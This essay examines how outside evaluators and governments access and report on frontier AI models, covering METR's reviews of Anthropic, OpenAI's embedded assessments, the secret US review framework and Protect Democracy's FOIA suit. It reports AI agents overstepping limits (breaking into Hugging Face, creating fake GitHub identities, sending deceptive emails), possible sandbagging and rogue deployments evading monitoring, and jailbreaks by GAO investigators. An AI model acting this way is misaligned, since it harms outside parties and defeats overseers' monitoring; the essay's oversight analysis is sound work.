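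The public does not know what the five other companies told officials, whether CAISI assessed the jailbreak before Lutnick wrote his letter, or whether the reported China-linked group was anything more than a garbled account of the Korean company, as Zvi suspected. These facts would help settle the matter, though some may have to stay secret. But Amazon could now publish its report, perhaps without the exploit code, since the press has printed the central prompt and Anthropic says that it blocks the technique almost every time and that the flaws Fable 5 found were minor and already known. Researchers could then run the same tests on Fable 5 and competing models without relying on Anthropic's word or on Moussouris's.

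## Independent evaluators with access inside AI companies

Katie Moussouris could judge Amazon's report only because Anthropic sent it to her, and her access was limited to that document. Independent evaluators, organisations outside both the developer and government that test models or check a developer's claims, now get more access. Since 2025 some AI companies have let them read internal documents and question staff, and in 2026 a few evaluators have worked inside the companies' offices. What the public can learn from them depends on how much a company shows them and how much of it they may disclose.

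### What each kind of access adds

An ordinary customer can see what a model does but often cannot tell why. If a model declines to help attack a company's network, for example, it may lack the skill, or its safeguards may have stopped it. The difference matters to a deployment decision because only a model with the skill becomes dangerous when someone breaks its safeguards. Even so, Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and public products.

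Evaluators can resolve that doubt by testing a version of the model without safeguards. But a low score is still hard to interpret, because the testers may have given the model poor tools, or the model may be deliberately performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that METR's access was good enough to get results comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally. Another was that nobody had observed the model sandbagging at any point in its training.

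Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and sandbagging might show there. Evaluators ask for the raw text because a summary could leave out evidence of it. But the chain of thought is good evidence only if training has not shaped it. If a company penalised a model for writing about deception, the model might end up deceiving people without writing about it, and nobody could detect this from the text alone.

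Evaluators need internal documents, including training records, as well as access to models. Documents contain only what somebody thought worth writing down, but staff can fill some of the gaps. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio. Evaluators who work in the company's offices also have an advantage over those who receive the same files by email, because they can come back the next day with another question and may notice things nobody thought to send.

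Each step also gives the evaluator more secrets that could leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. This protects the developer but also stops METR's other specialists from checking the work. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer would still have some reason to ask about its security before handing over training records.

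### Levels of assurance

Readers need to know how far to believe evaluators, as well as what the evaluators saw. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), as part of a plan for what they call frontier AI auditing. Auditors would use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

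| Level | What auditors can do | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Speak mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
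| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and cover the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Today, a favourable audit is good evidence about a company if the company answered the auditors honestly, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers were honest. Cryptographic methods that prove a claim without revealing the underlying data might eventually help auditors check those answers.

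Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess whole companies, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. They also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which may happen within days if a developer changes its model. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. Another body would audit the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the accountants of American listed companies. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do this kind of work and would have more of it under the plan.

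### One company's argument

METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 began that August, when the company gave a small METR team the draft. Anthropic had chosen the subject, defined the risk and listed nine routes by which sabotage might lead to catastrophe, from poisoned training data to interference with decisions inside governments. METR's job was to comment on the argument and on Anthropic's planned redactions, but it could choose its own follow-up questions. It saw the unredacted report, sample data from earlier tests and an internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team.

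In the most revealing exchange, Anthropic initially answered the checklist by saying that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that anyone had lied. METR's question led the company to check a claim it had believed, and readers of the published report would have had no reason to ask about it.

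METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the written answers, to check whether the answers were true. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had managed only one interview by the time it finished its review. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a very limited check. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power that went into the newer model.

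METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might pursue bad ends "instinctively", without writing any reasoning about them, though METR thought this unlikely given the model's limited abilities. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new, because Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier ones. Getting those issues fixed may be the most useful thing the evaluators did, but readers of the published version see little of it.

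METR judged the redactions by their extent, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any point in dispute. It found them small and on balance justified, and it got Anthropic to describe some of the withheld evidence in the public text. METR (2026) applied the same four criteria the following March to a report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. A nondisclosure agreement also gave Anthropic the right to review METR's own text before publication, but Anthropic changed nothing. METR understood that the review was only meant to catch confidential information, but this understanding was informal, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept to it if METR had reached an unfavorable conclusion.

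METR's next reviews were more critical. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, and METR thought that the sample, the questions and the framing made the results weak evidence about overall risk. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to keep the survey and other internal evidence out of the public report.

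### Four companies at once

METR's evaluators set their own question for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They asked whether AI agents working inside the participating companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and sustain it despite the company's security and monitoring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR its most capable internal model, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

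METR concluded that AI agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. Ordinary users could not have tested this because they never encounter the models and safeguards involved.

None of the companies could block the public report. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. But any company could leave before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not disclose that it had left. The public therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left once it saw what METR was finding.

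METR disclosed other compromises. It mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explained that its work depends on strong working relationships with them. These omissions may not matter much for assessing the industry as a whole, but a government department choosing between two developers' models would want the comparison that METR avoided.

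### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. If the speedup is large, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company started the process with METR earlier in the year and left METR free to draw its own conclusions. METR organised those conclusions around questions it had published separately in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews.

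*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's findings, lists what the evaluators saw: data on the main training stages and the computing power each used, benchmark results for unreleased models, forecasts for future ones, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up.

METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

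The estimate rested mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities devised by Epoch AI. METR's best estimate was that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's early scores understated its models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so METR's confidence in a figure near two must rest partly on other evidence.

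Some of that evidence is public. METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, and guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. METR found such reports hard to interpret. If the company is moving only twice as fast, either its staff are exaggerating or AI is mostly speeding up work that was not holding the company back.

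Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the text. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended substantially on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR accounts for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, in a table of what it could and could not discuss and in notes elsewhere in the text. According to METR, some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they hide.

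Zvi notes that Anthropic also cut the analysis of bottlenecks, the limits that might slow research down, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, so it sees a substantial risk of still faster acceleration. But its understanding of several bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its present view. Outside specialists could have helped most with this question, but they don't have the analysis to examine.

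McCandlish objects to giving rivals a roadmap partly on safety grounds. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed at length, he argues that faster rivals would increase the risks that worry METR, and says that Anthropic is still assessing the trade-off. This is a good reason to hide the causes of the acceleration, but a weaker reason to hide evidence of its size, which would give a rival little to copy. It also doesn't rule out showing the full text to a second evaluator or a regulator, since neither is a rival. Commercial secrets also lose their value. In December 2026 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed information about training compute that outsiders had been guessing at all year, so setting a fixed date to reconsider each redaction might do the company little harm.

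### Two versions of the same risk report

METR read both the public and private text of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so the report helps show how access changes a verdict. In the public text, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private text, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

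If 1.97 was right, the published sentence was true, but a company at that pace makes two years of progress in a year and about six days. Most readers of "not yet" would have imagined a wider gap, and without the private figures they could not correct that impression. METR judged in its 5 November review that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, so its public wording may have been an honest summary, but it could also have published the estimate together with its doubts. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the November assessment and thought the company had already crossed that threshold.

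METR's 5 November review covered the report's section on automated research. The private text of that section was less flattering to the company than the public text, as one would expect if companies publish their more favourable evidence, but one section of one report is too little to establish a pattern. Private evidence can also help a company. In 2025 METR could agree that the low risk extended to Opus 4.1 only because it had seen redacted details of how that model differed from Opus 4.

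### Trusting a verdict without the evidence

Brundage and colleagues point out that people in other industries rely on auditors who review confidential information and publish only their conclusions. Investors, for example, accept an accountant's opinion without seeing the ledgers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a post written in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of auditing AI risk is premature. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Evaluators who judge a risk to be low therefore have no agreed rules to apply, as accountants do, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop such rules while the judgment stays opaque.

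METR's work inside Anthropic supports Cotra's argument. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports disagreement and uncertainty within METR's own team. When people who have read everything disagree, a summary of their majority view is a poor substitute for the evidence. But her argument applies to some secrets more than others. Researchers can develop better standards without customer data or a working jailbreak, but they need test results and the conditions under which the company obtained them, which are among the things Anthropic is most reluctant to publish.

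### The terms announced in October and November 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent evaluation.

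*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) describes three tiers of access, with only METR's six people in the highest. On 14 October, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about limits on access and redactions, Reuters reported. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. It compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison is generous, since a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

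These terms should also limit what Anthropic can cut. Under a separate arrangement, for the assessment that ended in October, it could redact anything non-public. It may now ask METR to remove only material in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Information about what drives the speed of its research does not obviously fit any of these categories, yet Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as an example of what it cannot share publicly. The METR team's first report should help show how narrow the categories are in practice.

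OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme divides the work among METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how to oversee AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the move to political pressure, and OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord.

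| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Its findings, without a veto; it can dispute redactions in public |
| SecureBio, for Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence |
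| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one very large training run | Its findings, subject to redactions and requested delays |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Its findings, except results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research will embed six researchers at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may withhold information from them for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats "meta-transparency", Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as essential. Granting this right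 places almost no burden on a developer, and readers need the information to decide how much to discount a favourable finding.

The assessments' narrow scopes are a more serious weakness than the redactions. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that it agreed to something narrower. An evaluator can study one training run thoroughly and learn nothing about a dangerous decision made elsewhere in the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week first stage. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second stage in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model, which matters most for judging those decisions.

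Three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They may hold a grievance, but they also know the company. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access despite Altman's promise. OpenAI apparently dismissed the three on the grounds that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, their former colleagues may now hesitate to volunteer information to evaluators. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

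### How independent the evaluators are

Every arrangement described so far depends on the company's consent. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. This matters even if a company doesn't pick a lenient evaluator, because evaluators know it could invite someone else next time. A reader commenting on METR's four-company report wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would require standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Laws requiring audits would prevent companies from going without one, but might still let them choose the auditor.

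METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid depending on the companies' money. It accepts no payment for its assessments, relies on donations, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. But it accepts free access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. A team working in Anthropic's office on Anthropic's laptops meets the financial condition better than the operational one. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down, and thezvi thinks its task looks a lot like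 contract work.

Evaluators' publication rights have improved quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but by October 2026 Anthropic had given up its veto over METR's findings. Meanwhile, Anthropic's redactions grew from a few technical details in 2025 to most of the key evidence in November 2026. The two changes may be connected, since a company has to redact more as evaluators get closer to what it considers valuable.

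METR has published unwelcome verdicts and kept its access. Only three months after the critical review of May 2026, Anthropic let it in for eleven weeks, and it gave METR an office in October. This record counts considerably in METR's favor, but METR has admitted that it sometimes dropped unflattering claims, so readers cannot assume the published criticisms are complete.

There are also few evaluators. A small team can find a lot. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But a small team cannot read everything, and a company can overwhelm it with honest disclosure as easily as it can withhold a file. Specialists are so scarce that METR has assessed all four of the largest American developers and has agreements to work inside two of them. If METR misreads the evidence, few people have enough access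 to notice. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and OpenAI's protocols also provide for them, but strict rules would leave even fewer evaluators. A second evaluator with the same access, chosen by someone other than the company, would probably help readers more than a larger METR team, though more people would then have to protect Anthropic's secrets.

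## Government testing and the rules on disclosure

METR can read Anthropic's records because Anthropic lets it. Governments depend less on developers' permission because they can employ their own testers and pass laws that make developers publish what they know or hire an auditor. Since June 2026, the US government has reviewed several frontier models before release under rules it keeps secret. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have instead passed laws that make developers disclose more.

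### How a model goes through federal review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, he had called off signing an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* thought the two versions were almost identical, except that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30.

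The process begins with a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop it. The benchmark does not cover whether a model helps with biological weapons or deceives its users. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its model's results but has no right to them.

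The director of the NSA then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency and not to a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI, the government's most experienced civilian tester, is part of NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, and many of the other leading laboratories have since agreed to do the same. The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives NIST's director a consultative role in designing the process. The choice of agency matters to outsiders because NIST normally publishes its standards and invites comments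 on them, while the NSA is usually less open.

Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days. Under the White House text, this period is counted back from the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", although press accounts usually describe it as 30 days before public release. These partners are organisations that get the model early so that they can repair their own systems. A model could therefore spend a month with the government and some weeks more with the partners before the public sees it. The developer and the government choose the partners together. Being chosen is valuable, because a bank that gets a powerful hacking model early can find its own weaknesses before criminals do and get ahead of other banks.

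After that, the developer may release the model. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer that thinks the NSA has mislabelled its model, or a hospital that wanted to be a trusted partner, has no formal decision to appeal.

Critics doubt that the process is as voluntary as it looks. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed the next day. Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI,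 so the claim that it feared the same treatment as Anthropic is an inference, though an easy one to make. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, similarly concludes that laboratories probably calculate that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

### The framework nobody published

The order also required a framework for how developers would take part. Officials finished it by the deadline and briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia at the White House on 4 August. They told the companies they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it later that month, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

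The public's knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". A mix of officials reviews the models, which are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

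The framework does not cover open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nolan (2026) observed in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this leaves out the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which worry Washington most. There is a case for leaving open models out, since a government cannot usefully hold back a model that people have already copied. But American companies that publish their models fear that customers will prefer rivals whose products the government has reviewed. This is an ordinary dispute about industrial policy, and public debate about it seems unlikely to help an attacker.

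Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. The phrase could refer to the developer's own staff or to government employees. Nolan took it to mean the developer's staff, which would be a significant restriction, because companies often use a new model internally for some time before they sell it. An outsider who criticised the framework for restricting developers too much, or praised it for dealing with internal use, would be relying on one reading of a secondhand summary.

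### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The White House at first gave no reason for the secrecy. One official told Axios only that the administration would not broadcast things to everyone just because they were unclassified. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing the most important technology in the world by "secret, voluntary rules". In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported.

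Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, went further and used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone obtain federal records unless an exemption applies. It wrote to four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) disclaims any interest in classified information, including the benchmark and its thresholds. The group asked for the text of the framework, the terms on which companies take part, the names of the participants, and the criteria for granting or withholding access.

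They also wanted the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. Companies that share information through it rely on a law that protects them from liability and was due to expire on 30 September. A senior official had acknowledged that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension. Members of Congress had to decide whether to extend the law without having seen the terms of a programme that depended on it.

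The complaint also cites the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and the independent groups METR and Redwood Research had published their own reconstruction from about 1,300 agent transcripts. They found that some 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. But researchers trying to prevent a repeat could not find out whether the government's review tests for this kind of behaviour. If it tests only cyber capability, as the order's wording suggests, a model could be harmless by that measure and still do things its developer never asked for.

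The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy answered first, releasing 132 pages in mid-September. Almost everything was redacted. The AI critic Gary Marcus reproduced some of the pages, and in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) he found little to report except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

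Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for all four agencies, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described the refusal as coming despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. FOIA cases often involve agreements about which records an agency will look for and by when, but such agreements don't oblige it to release what it finds.

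The refusal was still more informative than the 132 pages. In a FOIA lawsuit the government normally supplies a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The first two columns below summarise the account of this index in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The third contains suggestions for what officials could disclose without releasing the records.

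| Withheld record | Grounds officials gave | What they could probably disclose |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 7 pages, 31 July | National security; a law on sharing cyber threat information; internal deliberation | Definitions, time limits and who decides |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 46 pages, 25 June to 17 September | National security; the same law; confidential business information | Selection criteria, and the number of partners by sector and country |
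| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 7 pages, 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice | The statutes the government relies on |

The index shows that a written framework exists and that officials had been clearing partners for early access since at least 25 June, more than a month before they finished it. It lists nothing described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. Officials pointed only to the draft order for the legal authority behind both programmes, and that order is two months older than the framework. They may have had sound legal advice in May that also covers what they wrote in July, but an outsider cannot tell.

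The national security exemption looks like one of the weaker grounds. It applies only to properly classified information, yet in August a White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. He may have spoken loosely, or officials may have classified the document afterwards. The executive order on classification allows them to do so even after a FOIA request, if a senior official personally takes part in the decision on each document. In their letter, officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which matches none of the three levels in that order. The closest is "exceptionally grave damage", the test for Top Secret. It would be surprising if officials had given that marking to rules they had explained to a group of technology companies.

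The exemption for internal deliberation also fits poorly with a text that officials discussed with the companies it applies to. The exemption for business information is stronger where the partners' names come from customer lists that the developers supplied in confidence. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims in the documents it examined in early November. Protect Democracy's lawyers have a good argument against keeping the entire framework secret, but they haven't read it either, and a judge who does may disagree.

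### What the government could publish

Because the White House has said little in public, outsiders have to infer the case for secrecy from what disclosure might do. Keeping the benchmark secret is the easiest part to defend, because developers who had the questions could train models on them, which would make the scores much less meaningful. Attackers might also learn which techniques and targets the NSA worries about most. Critics mostly accept this, and Protect Democracy did not ask for the benchmark.

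De Mooy thinks pre-release review is reasonable and wants it to have published thresholds and fixed time limits. She points out that export rules have long worked this way. The government publishes the encryption key length or processor speed at which a product needs a licence, but keeps its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the level of computing power or automated hacking ability that triggers a review.

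The same export rules illustrate the risk. After the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the limits, so the Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later. An AI developer could similarly aim just below a published score, perhaps by training a model to do badly on one kind of test. De Mooy's scheme partly deals with this by separating a public screen from the secret benchmark. It would work better if officials could also call in a model that fell below the screen but worried them for other reasons, though they would have to use that power sparingly so that companies could still predict which models would be called in.

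Publishing a list of trusted partners would help thieves locate a model that criminals cannot yet buy. That is a good reason to withhold the names, at least until the model is on general sale, when most of the danger has passed. It is not a reason to withhold the criteria for choosing partners. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's, or holding back a company's model while approving a rival in which his family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. Published criteria would not prevent such favouritism, but they would give excluded organisations grounds to complain and require officials to explain exceptions.

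The government could also help by reporting how many models it had reviewed, how many it had labelled as covered, how long the reviews took and how often it had asked a company to delay a release. Half-yearly figures would be safer than monthly ones, which might identify the company concerned because there are only a handful of developers. Companies have already made much of this public. OpenAI disclosed the request to limit GPT-5.6, Google announced that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, and Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". The public therefore hears about the reviews that companies choose to mention. CBS News reported that neither the companies nor the administration have to release the results, or even confirm that a review took place.

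An appeal requires a decision that somebody can challenge. The simplest appeal process would give the developer written reasons for a label or a request to delay, classified if necessary, and a review by officials who did not make the decision. The Center for American Progress asks for more, including mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to override a restriction. It accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its proposals would let officials act first if they explained their decision soon afterwards.

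### Official testers who do publish

Other government testers have disclosed more. In late 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. UK AISI has kept publishing, even when the results were embarrassing. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Nolan, the models had created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there.

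UK AISI explained that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. It also acknowledged that it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and that it did not fully understand why they had left the test environment. Outsiders can use these details to interpret the results. With so few underlying behaviours, the count of 17 for Anthropic to two doesn't show that one model is eight times as dangerous as the other. Ordinary customers would also not have seen the same thing, since they use the models with safeguards on. If UK AISI had published only the count, readers would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion.

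In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor whose report on the Patriot missile vindicated the missile's critics, published tests in which its investigators covertly tried to get Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to help plan an attack. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots a scenario involving explosives and the other two an attack on the electricity grid. The investigators got past the safeguards of all four in under 12 hours of testing each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. They judged the resulting plans largely viable, though they had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience.

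GAO withheld its prompts and its methods for bypassing the safeguards, and did not name the platforms in its detailed findings. It published a summary of the companies' objections with its own answers. It agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms. OpenAI asked it to clarify where the details in the plans had come from. That is a fair question about uplift, because a plan that an experienced investigator could have written without help is weak evidence about what the chatbot added. Readers can't settle the question without the transcripts. But without publishing anything that would help someone build a bomb, the report lets them see what GAO did, what it left out and what the companies dispute.

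These examples make it harder to argue that a government cannot describe its testing at all, so the White House needs a reason for secrecy that is specific to its own framework. The NSA may be unable to be as open, since its tests may reveal more about its methods than a fake GitHub account does.

### What developers must disclose by law

American states and the EU have concentrated on developers, and their laws differ from the federal framework in how they decide which models they cover. Mintz's *AI Washington Report, July 2026 Edition* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of computing power. The EU does the same for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret federal benchmark with the EU's published criteria. Even when a threshold is public, only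 the developer knows for certain whether a model crosses it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

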